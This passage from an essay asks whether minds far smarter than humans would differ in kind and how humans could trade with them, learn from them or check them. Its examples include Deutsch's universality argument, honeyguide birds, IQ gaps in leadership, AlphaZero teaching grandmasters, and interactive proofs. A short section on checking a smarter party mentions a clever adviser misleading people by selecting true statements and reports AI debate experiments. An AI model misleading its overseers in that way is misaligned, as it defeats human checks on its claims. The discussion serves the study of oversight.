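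The post that makes the logarithmic argument also predicts that the advantage of higher intelligence will grow along with the compute needed to reach it. It argues that the outcome of a contest of intelligence depends on the difference between two IQs, not their ratio, and that a lead of 100 points is enough to win reliably if the smarter side can choose the kind of contest. It imagines ten opponents with IQs of 100, 200, 300 and so on up to 1000. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 50 points, each opponent after the first would take a hundred times as much effective compute to train as the one before, and would beat it nearly every time.

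## Is there a further difference in kind above human intelligence?

Someone can lose nearly every game to a better player and still be able to understand how she wins. A club chess player who loses to a grandmaster can go through the moves afterwards and learn what went wrong, but a dog could never learn this, however many games it watched. Some people think a mind far above the human range would leave humans in the dog's position. Others think humans have already passed the last threshold for understanding, so they would only ever be in the club player's position.

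### The case that humans can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, takes the more hopeful view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* and, more briefly, in his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. His argument, which others have repeated online, is roughly as follows.

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
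3. A human brain can carry out the basic operations of a universal computer.
4. Brains are slow and forgetful, but technology, from pencils to computers, can make up for both.
5. So humans can think anything that any other mind can think.

If this is right, humans are *universal learners*, meaning that with enough time and aids they could understand anything any mind can understand. A smarter mind might understand something sooner, but humans could always learn it eventually. Deutsch therefore rejects the worry that humans could be to an AI as insects are to humans.

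In the book, Deutsch compares this threshold to one in the history of number systems. Roman numerals run out of symbols for large numbers unless someone invents new ones. With ten digits and place value, people can write any whole number, so no later invention can add to the whole numbers they can write. But they can't write a half with those digits until someone adds fractions or a decimal point, and even then they can't write out the square root of two in full. A system can be universal for one purpose and limited for another, so Deutsch needs a reason to think that human understanding has no such limits.

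He also argues that believing in facts only superhumans could explain is like believing in the supernatural. That comparison seems unfair, because quantum theory isn't supernatural even though chimpanzees can't understand it.

### A universal computer can be very stupid

The premise about universal computers is solid. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. He proved that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape begins with a description of the other's rules. A patient person with pencil and paper can do the same. No finite brain or computer is strictly universal, because some programs need more storage than it could ever have, but this limit applies to every physical mind.

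But universality of this kind is very easy to achieve. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin published a universal machine with only 22 rules. If Deutsch's first premise is right, this machine could in principle compute whatever Einstein's brain computed, given a long enough tape and the right program. Nobody would say that it understands physics or could learn physics from a textbook. An ant's nervous system might be universal in the same sense.

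Defenders of the argument reply that nobody can teach an ant to run a program, whereas humans can learn to do so and even invented the idea. This is a good reply, but it changes the claim from one about computing to one about learning. Nobody has defined a universal learner as exactly as Turing defined a universal computer and then shown that humans meet the definition.

A universal learner could naturally be defined as one that, after seeing enough of any sequence of 0s and 1s that a computer program could produce, predicts the rest correctly. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computer program can meet this definition. For any learning program, someone could write a second program that runs a copy of the learner at each step and outputs the opposite of its prediction. The learner would get every digit of that output wrong, although another learner with the second program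 built in would predict it perfectly.

Sequences like this are contrived, and Deutsch is more interested in explanations than in predictions from past data. Someone could explain the trick to a human in a sentence. But Putnam's result shows that a proof about universal computers doesn't carry over to learners.

Some AI researchers deny that humans are general learners. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that people think they are general learners only because they can't perceive their blind spots. They doubt that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess, except by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. One of them, Yann LeCun, had already argued publicly about this with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence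 "complete BS"*, LeCun said that humans "suck" at chess because they lack the memory to search through possible moves. Hassabis replied that brains are approximate Turing machines, able in theory to learn anything computable, and that it was amazing that humans had invented chess.

Both men can be right about chess, because playing it well against the clock and understanding it are different abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that the space of possible problems is so vast that humans can handle only a tiny fraction of it. For example, there are about 10^308 rules for giving a yes-or-no answer based on ten yes-or-no facts. But nearly all of them are patternless lists of answers that no mind could do more than memorise, so they don't show that humans are missing anything.

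A harder problem for Deutsch is that many people never master calculus, or even decimals. If being a universal learner is all or nothing, either everyone has the ability or some people have it and others don't. A sharp cutoff among humans would be odd, because people just above and just below it would have very similar brains. If the ability comes in degrees, some other mind could have more of it than any human does.

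Deutsch's defenders can say that everyone is able to learn calculus, and that people who fail at it lacked time, interest or good teaching. This may be true of many people who gave up on mathematics at school. The psychologist John Carroll similarly suggested in 1963 that a student's aptitude be treated as the amount of time the student needs to learn something. But if someone would need 300 years to learn calculus, being able to learn it in principle is of little practical use.

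### Carrying out every step

The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted much of this reasoning years before Deutsch's book. Bostrom (1998) wrote in a mailing-list post, *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, that humans could in principle simulate any computable superintelligence step by step, and so do whatever it could do.

However, a person could carry out every step of a computation without understanding why it gives the result it does. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has about 124 million adjustable numbers and uses roughly 250 million additions and multiplications to produce each word or part of a word. A person who did one of these operations every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need almost 80 years per word and would still have no idea why that word came next.

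The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle wanted to show that computers don't understand anything, which many philosophers dispute. One popular reply is that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese, even though the man doesn't. In the same way, if humans simulated a superintelligence on paper, the understanding might belong to the simulation and not to them.

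Deutsch uses the word "thinking" only for processes that create explanations. He argues, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that every thinking being must create them in the same basic way, by guessing and then criticising the guesses. But two minds could use this method and still differ in which guesses they can come up with. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch admits that there could be other levels of universality, though he knows of no good argument for them.

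The premise about aids has a similar weakness. A notebook can store any number of facts, but a reader still has to see how they fit together. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people experienced in reading statistical graphs to interpret graphs of interacting variables. Participants were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three. With five they did no better than chance, even though all the information was in front of them.

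People often get around this limit by grouping things. Engineers treat thousands of transistors in a computer as one part with a known function, then combine those parts into larger ones, so they don't have to keep track of every transistor. This is probably how humans have come to understand most complicated things, and it explains why aids have taken them so far. Grouping works only if the thing divides into parts that people can understand one at a time, and nobody knows whether everything worth understanding does.

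### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes problems that may not divide in this way. Their many parts would depend on each other, with no intermediate steps that anyone could check separately, and solving them might require new concepts too deep or complicated for humans to discover or use. Bostrom suggests that some strategy, art and scientific breakthroughs could involve such problems. He also speculates that philosophy progresses slowly because the human brain is badly suited to it, so that even the most celebrated philosophers can barely do it, like dogs walking on their hind legs.

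*Superintelligence 5* summarises the book's distinction between three ways a mind could be superintelligent. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at tasks they can divide up. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, even if it is no faster or better at the tasks humans can do.

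The best argument for a separate category of quality is Bostrom's example of a dog. Speeding up a dog's brain wouldn't make it equivalent to a human's, and a million dogs working together wouldn't discover algebra. But the example doesn't show that humans are limited in the same way. Deutsch would say that humans have crossed the threshold that dogs never have.

Bostrom also thinks that any of the three could eventually build the others. A team of humans might solve a problem beyond human understanding by building a mind that could solve it. In that sense, humans and a quality superintelligence could accomplish the same things. But the humans would have to take the solution on trust if they couldn't understand it.

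### Questions that human concepts can't reach

Some philosophers have argued that human minds have fixed limits. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which humans can hope to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. A rat can learn its way through many mazes, but it will never learn one that requires turning at every prime-numbered junction, because it can't form the idea of a prime. Chomsky thinks humans must have similar limits, because the human mind is a biological organ. The inborn structure that makes children good at learning language should also make people bad at learning other things.

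Colin McGinn named this idea *cognitive closure* in 1989. A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. McGinn's example is the relation between consciousness and the brain. Looking inward shows us our experiences but not the brain. When we look at a brain, we see cells and signals, and when we try to explain them, we only come up with more physical things. So neither route gives us the concept that would connect consciousness to the brain. McGinn thinks the missing explanation may be ordinary, and that a different kind of mind might find it easily.

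Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, replied that animals are a poor comparison. A monkey can't answer questions about electrons, but it can't understand the questions either, so it isn't even puzzled. Humans do understand the question of how the brain produces consciousness, or at least seem to. This is a fair objection to the comparison with a rat, but not to an example Thomas Nagel had given in 1986. Nagel imagined people who never develop mentally beyond the age of nine. They could speak and ask sensible questions, but could never understand general relativity. If nobody else existed, they might well conclude that nothing was beyond their understanding.

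McGinn's argument also relies on a narrow view of how people form concepts. Nobody can picture an electron as quantum theory describes it, but physicists can use mathematics to reason about electrons very well. In 2017 Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argued from such cases that humans can grasp a theory even if it feels baffling.

Chomsky gives a decent reason to expect that humans have some limits, but there is no agreed example of one. An example would be hard to recognise, because an unsolved question might be impossible for humans to answer or just difficult. Some questions could also be impossible for any mind to answer, and those would not separate humans from anyone smarter.

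### Could such a step happen only once?

*How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that language was a one-off change, which gives a different reason to expect no further difference in kind. If language accounts for most of the gap between humans and other apes, we can infer little from the size of that gap about the gap between humans and smarter minds. In that case, smarter minds might be "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

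The argument shows that another leap of this size isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't rule one out, because humans could lack some ability other than language. An ape without language could hardly have identified language as something it lacked. People today are in much the same position, so their failure to name a missing ability is weak evidence about whether one exists.

Language could also be a crude version of something better. One reader of the post pointed out that an AI could copy everything an expert knows instead of teaching it, and that two AI minds might merge. Human speech carries only about 39 bits a second, according to a 2019 comparison of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. If each connection stored one bit, saying it all aloud would take about 80,000 years.

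The post's author accepts that copying and speed would give AI systems great advantages, but doubts that these advantages would make the systems incomprehensible. Another reader replied that a genius running at 10,000 times human speed on 10,000 processors would be a god for all practical purposes. That would amount to 100 million years of a genius's thinking every year.

How much this would help depends on the problem. If each added element doubles the work, 100 million times as much thinking lets someone handle only about 27 more elements. The author suspects that many tasks requiring intelligence are hard in roughly this way, and that the human brain's methods may already be fairly close to the best possible. In that case, smarter minds would gain mainly from more resources.

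A third reader doubted that human brains are anywhere near the best possible at writing code or mathematical papers, because these tasks are so recent that evolution has had almost no time to adapt brains to them. As an example of what people miss, the reader cited a simple component of neural networks whose advantages a paper in *Nature* explained in 2000. AI researchers ignored it for about a decade and then adopted it almost everywhere. The author replied that any mind with limited computing power has to take shortcuts, so it will sometimes miss things that look obvious later. That is true, but it doesn't show that humans miss as little as possible.

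### The least able builders of a civilisation

Bostrom gives a more general reason to think that humans are far from the best possible thinkers. In *Superintelligence*, he suggests that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Our ancestors became more intelligent in small steps, so if they started a civilisation soon after they became able to, they had little more than the minimum intelligence needed.

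The delay of roughly 100,000 years between modern-sized brains and farming counts little against this, because evolution is slow. If brains tripled in size over three million years at a steady rate, they grew by less than 4% in each 100,000 years. A species that began farming 100,000 years after reaching the threshold would still be very close to it, at least in brain size.

Deutsch instead attributes the delay to cultures that suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that hardly anyone invented anything. He thinks our ancestors could already create explanations long before modern humans appeared. If so, people may have been capable of building a civilisation for far longer than 100,000 years, and brains could have grown well past the minimum needed in that time. But Deutsch infers this suppression mostly from how slow progress was, which small populations that kept losing skills could also explain.

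Even if Bostrom is right, humans could still be universal learners. The first people to use place value may have been slow and careless at arithmetic, but they could write every whole number we can. Humans could likewise be the slowest and most forgetful minds that can understand everything. Bostrom's argument is good evidence that other minds could be much faster and more reliable than ours, but not that they could understand things we never could.

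### A proof that takes a million years

Speed and memory may be enough to create something very like a difference in kind. Bostrom took this middle position in 1998. He thought humans could in principle do whatever a superintelligence could, but that in practice its advantage might be so great that calling it qualitatively superior would be the least misleading description. He wrote that a gifted child from ancient Rome who grew up today could learn to do what we do, but that no amount of education would make us the equals of a superintelligence.

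Suppose a mathematical proof takes a million years of full-time work to understand, even in the shortest version a human could follow. At 2,000 hours a year, that is two billion hours. A mathematician with a forty-year career could get through 1/25,000 of it. A mind that thought a million times as fast and never rested would finish in 83 days. Every step could be simple enough for a student, so the proof would be comprehensible to humans in principle, but no human would live long enough to understand it.

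Teamwork would help only partly. A million mathematicians could go through the proof in a year if it divided neatly into a million parts, but each of them would understand only a millionth of it. In a chain of 25,000 mathematicians, each taking over when the previous one retired, every newcomer would have to learn the earlier parts of the proof, and by assumption no summary could replace the full version.

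Mistakes would be less of an obstacle than one might expect, because people could check each other's work. If each step takes a minute, the proof has 120 billion steps. A person working alone would need an error rate of about one in 170 billion to have an even chance of getting every step right, which no human could manage. But suppose a person gets one step in a thousand wrong, and three others check every step, each missing one mistake in a thousand. Only one step in a trillion would then contain an error that nobody caught. Checking would raise the total work from one million years to four million. The calculation also assumes that the checkers don't all overlook the same mistakes, which is optimistic for difficult steps.

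Mathematicians know that proofs this long exist, at least within a fixed set of axioms and rules. Kurt Gödel's methods can be used to write a statement of arithmetic that means "this statement has no proof with fewer than 120 trillion symbols". The axioms imply this statement, because a computer could in principle check every shorter string of symbols and find that none is a proof. But if the axioms prove only true statements, any proof of it must have at least 120 trillion symbols. Reading that many at 1,000 symbols a minute would take a million working years.

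Yet a human can see in a minute that the statement is true, because if it had a shorter proof, the axioms would have proved something false. This argument works because the human reasons about the axioms from outside and assumes that they prove only truths. So a task that takes a million years with one set of ideas can take a minute with a better one. A smarter mind might have many such ideas. If it could teach them to humans, some of its longest proofs would become short enough for humans to follow, and it might be able to give humans a way to check the others.

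## Can minds far apart in ability interact?

Checking a proof that someone else found is one way of dealing with a smarter mind. People also call to each other, trade, teach and make plans together, and some of these dealings require far more of the weaker party than others. A dog can come when its owner whistles, but it can't help her choose a mortgage. Whether humans could have "meaningful interaction" with a far more able mind may likewise depend on the kind of dealing, so the general question isn't very useful. The table arranges five kinds as a rough ladder, starting with the lowest rung.

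| Kind of dealing | What the weaker party must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Signalling | Notice a signal and respond to it in a suitable way |
| Exchange | Connect what it gives with what it gets, and do its part reliably |
| Teaching | Learn something new and use it in cases it hasn't met before |
| Checking claims | Tell true claims from false ones without relying on the other party's honesty |
| Deciding together | Know what it wants, say so, and understand roughly what each option would lead to |

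These are requirements of ability only. Whether a stronger mind would want to deal with humans at all is a separate matter.

### Why people don't trade with ants

When someone suggests that a very powerful AI might trade with humans, a common reply is that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) takes this reply literally and asks why we don't.

Grace disagrees with the usual explanation for why we don't trade with ants, which is that they have nothing we want and that we could take it if they did. She thinks living ants could do a lot of useful work, while attacking a colony would get us some dirt and a few crumbs. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, dig tunnels, carry glue into cracks, watch buildings for smoke, and leave our kitchens. They could also chase other insects off crops, which farmers have used them for since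 about AD 400.

Grace estimates a wage for the ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms a day, which would cost about $3 if they accepted sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants that strips a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, and she guesses that less than that falls on the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners cost around $35 an hour. These are very rough guesses, but a day of work by the ants would cost less than an hour of human cleaning even at five times the wage.

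Grace concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. She allows that ants may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. But a simple bargain requires little understanding. If people could get ants to understand that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. Humans and AI systems can already talk to each other, so they don't face the main obstacle to trading with ants. An AI might have many concepts that humans could never grasp, but it wouldn't need those concepts to make a deal.

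One objection from readers of the essay was that the explanation "we can't communicate" overlooks the ants' lack of ability. Even if a chemist discovered the scent that means "go into the pipe", the ants couldn't tell whether the pipe was clean or what to do about an unexpected blockage. They would be reliable only at jobs very similar to those they evolved to do. The objection holds for most of the jobs on Grace's list, though not for leaving the kitchen. Humans are in a better position because they can follow instructions for tasks nobody has done before and ask questions when something goes wrong.

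Another objection is that the weaker side might not keep its bargains. Ants are small and hard to find, so a colony could eat the honey and come back the next day. One reader suspected that some humans would treat an offer like "leave or die" as an insult and devote themselves to sabotage. Even if only one person in a thousand refused to honour an agreement made on behalf of humanity, that would be about eight million people. Courts and police can enforce agreements between people and firms, but nobody has the power to commit all of humanity to anything.

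A third objection is that the stronger party may have easier ways to get what it wants than paying for it. Grace points out that nobody can steal an ant's labour, but people do get labour from other animals without bargaining. Beekeepers take a hive's honey and replace it with sugar syrup. Dog breeders turned wolves into animals that want to please us, and a dog that performs in films is rewarded with a biscuit however much its trainer earns. People have also enslaved others who shared their language and forced them to work without pay.

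The stronger party could also replace the weaker one. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Tractors and lorries did the same work for less, even though horses were no weaker or harder to instruct than before. The economic theory of *comparative advantage* offers a partial answer. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one can spend its time on what it does best. But the theory implies only that the weaker party can earn some wage, which may be less than it costs to keep a horse, or a person, alive. Grace accepts that AI systems may eventually be able to do everything humans can do, whereas ants can still do things we can't.

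So she is right that a huge difference in power doesn't by itself make exchange impossible. Most bargains require communication, but the weaker party also needs to be reliable and offer something the stronger one can't get more easily elsewhere.

### Bargains with birds and monkeys

Some wild animals meet these conditions. In parts of Africa, people look for wild bees' nests with the help of a small brown bird, the greater honeyguide. The bird chatters to attract someone's attention, then flies from tree to tree towards a nest. The hunters calm the bees with smoke, cut the nest open and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax they leave behind. The bird is good at finding nests but can't open them safely, and people have trouble finding nests on their own. In 1989 Hussein Isack and Heinz-Ulrich Reyer reported that in unfamiliar areas, Boran honey-hunters in Kenya took an average of 8.9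 hours to find a nest by themselves and 3.2 hours with a honeyguide.

Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique call honeyguides with a loud trill followed by a grunt, "brrr-hm". In *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016) tested whether the birds understand this as an offer to cooperate or just notice that humans are nearby. On experimental hunts, they played one of three kinds of recording: the traditional call, arbitrary words shouted by honey-hunters, or the call of another bird. The traditional call raised the chance that a honeyguide would guide them from about 33% to 66%, and the chance of finding a nest this way from 17% to 54%. Since the shouted words also revealed that people were there, the birds must have been responding to the particular call.

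The signals depend partly on local custom. The University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016) notes that Hadza hunters in Tanzania whistle a tune instead. Nobody trained or bred the birds for this work. According to *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation*, there is no conclusive evidence that they cooperate with any other honey-eating species, such as the honey badger.

The Yao see their cooperation with honeyguides as a bargain that the bird can enforce. They believe that a honeyguide that gets no wax will lead people to fewer nests in future, or to a dangerous animal instead. *To Bees or Not to Bees* (2025) confirms that honeyguides do sometimes lead people to animals other than bees, but concludes that this is probably not a punishment. The hunters still give the birds wax. The bargain therefore holds without the bird understanding contracts, but it can cover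 only wax and honey, since hunters have no way to ask the bird for anything else, such as mushrooms.

The partnership between people and honeyguides has disappeared from many parts of Africa, probably in part because people, the stronger party, now have alternatives such as buying sugar or keeping bees in hives. For *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* (2025), Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues interviewed 83 honey-hunters and beekeepers. They found that the practice is still common in Eswatini, but mainly as a pastime for boys who herd cattle.

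Monkeys can make more flexible bargains. At the Uluwatu temple in Bali, long-tailed macaques steal visitors' glasses, hats and phones and return them for food. Jean-Baptiste Leca and colleagues reported in 2021 that young monkeys are worse at this than older ones, who seem to learn which objects people value. Older monkeys hold out for more or better food when they have something valuable. This is closer to ransom than to trade, but the monkeys have to understand that a phone is worth something to somebody else even though they can't eat it.

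In a 2006 laboratory study, Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos taught capuchin monkeys to swap metal discs for food. When one food became cheaper, the monkeys bought more of it, as human shoppers do. So trading and responding to prices in a simple way don't require language, although humans had to set up the market in the laboratory.

Dogs share many more signals with people. In 2002 Brian Hare and colleagues reported that dogs were better than chimpanzees at finding hidden food by following a person's pointing or gaze, even though chimpanzees beat dogs at many other mental tasks. Dogs can also learn from people. A border collie called Chaser learned the names of 1,022 toys over three years. When her trainers asked for a toy by a name she had never heard, she fetched the one toy in the pile whose name she didn't know.

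A guide dog takes some part in decisions. The owner decides where to go, but trainers teach the dog to disobey an order to step off the kerb if a car is coming. It doesn't need to understand the journey to do this, only to recognise one kind of danger that its owner can't see.

### Do people lose touch at 30 IQ points?

People often claim online that two people can't really communicate if their IQs are more than about 30 points apart. The idea seems to come from the American psychologist Leta Hollingworth, who studied twelve exceptionally bright children. Her own claim, in *Children Above 180 IQ Stanford-Binet* (published in 1942, after her death), was narrower. She thought that children choose leaders who are brighter than they are, but not too much brighter, and that a group won't follow a child whose IQ is more than about 30 points above its own.

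Even the narrower claim is hard to apply to adults. At that time, testers calculated a child's IQ by dividing mental age by actual age and multiplying by 100. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 160 therefore did as well on the test as an average sixteen-year-old. Other ten-year-olds might well find this child's games and vocabulary strange, but that has as much to do with growing up as with intelligence.

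In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton turned a similar idea into a mathematical model. He assumed that people follow a leader who is smarter than they are, but only if they can understand what the leader is talking about, and that they stop understanding at a gap of about one standard deviation, or 16 points on the scale he used. Anyone smarter than the leader is a potential critic. The leader's influence is then:

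influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

Here z is the number of standard deviations the leader is above the group's average, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. The first bracket gives the share of people who are less intelligent than the leader but still close enough to understand them, and the second gives the share of critics.

| Leader's IQ in a group averaging 100 | Followers who understand | Critics | Difference |
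|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 points |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 points |
| 132 | 14% | 2% | 11 points |
| 148 | 2% | 0.1% | 2 points |

The best IQ for a group's leader is at z = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.19 standard deviations above the group's average. If that average is higher, the best IQ for the leader rises by the same amount.

In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) tested this prediction on 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. Each manager took a short intelligence test, and the people around them, including subordinates, colleagues and bosses, rated how they led. The researchers assumed that the average subordinate had an IQ of about 106, so the model predicted that ratings would peak at an IQ near 124. After allowing for personality, age, sex, company and country, they found a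 peak at about 120, not significantly different from the prediction.

According to the British Psychological Society, others' ratings of managers' good leadership clearly declined beyond an IQ of 128. The cleverest managers were not more likely to lead in harmful ways, such as leaving people to fend for themselves. Only about 3% of the general population scores above 128, so the decline is probably based on few managers.

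The study's results fit the model impressively well, but they are weak evidence about communication. The ratings measured how people perceived a manager's leadership, and the University of Lausanne notes that they were not objective measures of performance. Cecil Gibb, another psychologist, once wrote that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand", but the study did not test whether subordinates understood their managers. The decline also becomes clear at a gap of only about 22 points from the average subordinate, and people that far apart can plainly hold a conversation, though they may find each other tiresome.

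Simonton also assumes the limit on understanding in his model rather than deriving it. He supposes that leaders don't simplify what they say, because doing so might seem condescending. If leaders could make everyone understand without annoying anyone, influence in the model would keep rising with intelligence, though more and more slowly. Good teachers simplify without annoying their students, and parents do the same with two-year-olds, across a far wider gap in ability than any in the study.

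Messages can also pass through intermediaries. A physicist with an IQ of 160 who is hopeless at explaining physics to ordinary people may be able to explain it to a science writer with an IQ of 130, who can then explain it to everyone else. Some detail will get lost, but most people learn about physics this way.

### What grandmasters learned from a machine

Chess and Go offer direct tests of whether people can learn from minds well above the human range, at least at those games. The most careful test used AlphaZero, which became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games.

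Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players don't. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible lines of play and prefers one. The researchers compared its neural network's activity along the preferred line with its activity along the rejected ones. They treated any pattern that was consistently stronger in the preferred line as a possible concept.

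They then applied two filters. First, they trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and kept the concept only if that version learned to find the right moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates, many of which probably applied to only one position. Second, they kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 1.75% of the original candidates remained.

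Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, took part in the human experiment. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

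All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The first three faced 12 puzzles at each stage and the fourth faced 16. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, where "correct" meant matching what AlphaZero would have played. The fourth player got only one more puzzle right. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and the final puzzles may have happened to be easier.

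The players' comments suggest real learning. One concept was to provoke a small weakness in the opponent's pawns and exploit it much later, in one line by sacrificing the queen. The player who studied it found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles at the start and in two of four at the end. The players described some of these ideas as "something new" and "not natural". In their notes, they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a more familiar one.

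The grandmaster who studied another concept, which involved valuing space above material, didn't learn it. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, but rejected its move in a later one because the opponent seemed able to keep an extra pawn.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, presents it as evidence that machines can teach people things at the highest human level. That seems fair for some concepts. AlphaZero did nothing to teach the players, and it couldn't explain its moves or answer questions. Researchers had to search its network and pick out examples, but the players still learned something. A machine that could explain itself would presumably do better.

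However, the pupils were among the best chess players in the world. The researchers chose them partly because they could probably take the next step with a little help. Nobody knows how much a club player would have learned from the same puzzles, though a grandmaster who understood them could probably pass on a simpler version.

Professional Go players have been learning from machines since AlphaGo. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a modern Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades but rose after AlphaGo appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties. For example, professionals used to think it was a mistake to invade an opponent's corner very early in the game, but AI programs did it constantly,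 and now people do too.

Some of this improvement may be memorisation. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied 749,190 professional moves from around the time a strong AI program became available to the public. Players improved most early in the game, where they can prepare by copying a program's moves. But an opponent soon departs from anything a player has memorised, and someone who has copied a move without understanding it won't know how to follow it up. Younger players improved more than older ones, which suggests that habits are one reason it is hard to learn from a machine.

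Learning from a stronger mind also means learning its mistakes. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a top Go program in 14 games out of 15. He used a strategy that another program had discovered by probing for weaknesses. He slowly encircled a large group of stones, and the Go program failed to detect the danger. A pupil who had trusted the Go program's judgement completely would have missed the danger too.

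### How to check someone much cleverer

Computer scientists have found a way to check a claim when only the other party is clever enough to work out the answer. In an *interactive proof*, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, a checker with limited abilities questions a much more powerful prover, who may be lying.

In a standard example, a woman tells a colour-blind man that one of two balls is red and the other is green. They look identical to him, so he suspects she is making it up. He shows her one ball in each hand, puts his hands behind his back and secretly tosses a coin. If it comes up heads, he swaps the balls. Then he shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them.

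If the balls really are different colours, she will always know. If they are identical, she can only guess, and she has a 1/2 chance of being right. Her chance of guessing correctly k times in a row is:

chance of fooling the checker = 1/2^k

If the balls were the same colour, her chance of guessing correctly every time would be about one in a thousand after ten rounds and one in a million after twenty, however intelligent she is, because nothing she could see would depend on the coin. If she keeps answering correctly, the man ends up almost certain that the balls are different colours, but still has no idea what red looks like. So the ladder isn't strict, because someone can check a claim without being able to learn what the other party knows.

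The guarantee depends on the coin staying secret. A scratch on one ball or a nervous look from the man could reveal the answer, and a very clever liar would be better than most people at noticing such clues. The mathematical guarantee holds however intelligent the liar is, but only if the checker follows the procedure correctly.

The same idea works for long calculations. Suppose a prover claims that two complicated formulas always give the same result, and neither contains a power of x higher than x¹⁰⁰. Two different formulas of this kind can agree for at most 100 values of x. The checker can pick a number at random from the first million and try it in both. If the claim is false, the chance that it passes this test is at most 1 in 10,000.

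Building on this technique, Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a checker with a reasonable amount of time can use an interactive proof to verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory. This holds even if solving the problem would take far longer than the age of the universe. "Reasonable" here means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. One example is whether the first player in a complicated board game can force a win within 200 moves.

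The PCP theorem, a related result from 1992, shows that a prover can rewrite any formal proof so that a checker needs to read only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen symbols. If the claim being proved is false, the checker will notice a problem at least half the time, and can repeat the test until almost no doubt remains. A mathematician could therefore confirm that a claim is true, without learning why, even if its proof would take a million years to read, provided that a smarter mind had written the proof in this form and couldn't change it afterwards.

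These methods work only for claims with an exact meaning. An engineer could ask a superintelligent mind to prove, from a given set of equations, that a dam would hold back a given weight of water. But no proof could show that the people in the valley ought to move to make room for it. Someone could write a formula for the valley's welfare, and the mind could prove that its plan scores highest, but the proof wouldn't show that the formula captures what the people there care about. A clever adviser can also mislead people by carefully selecting true statements.

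One proposal for claims that nobody has stated precisely is to have two advisers argue about them. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two AI models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it. Human judges who hadn't read the story chose the right answer 88% of the time after the debate, compared with 60% without it. This is encouraging, but the judges lacked only information, and could have understood the story if they had read it. It is unclear whether debates would help as much when the judge lacks the ability to follow the subject.

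### Deciding together

Patients and surgeons each contribute something the other lacks, as honeyguides and honey-hunters do. They make decisions together even though most patients couldn't perform an operation or judge whether a surgeon had done it well. A singer with a tumour in her throat can say that she would rather risk a shorter life than lose her voice. The surgeon can tell her how likely each outcome is, but has to learn from her how much her voice matters to her.

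This works because the surgeon can describe the outcomes in words the patient understands. The patient doesn't need to follow the surgery, but she does need to know what her life would be like afterwards. Consulting someone would be much harder if the outcomes couldn't be described well in familiar terms. A four-year-old can tell her parents which of two houses has the nicer garden, but she can't say much about the mortgage, which may affect her life more.

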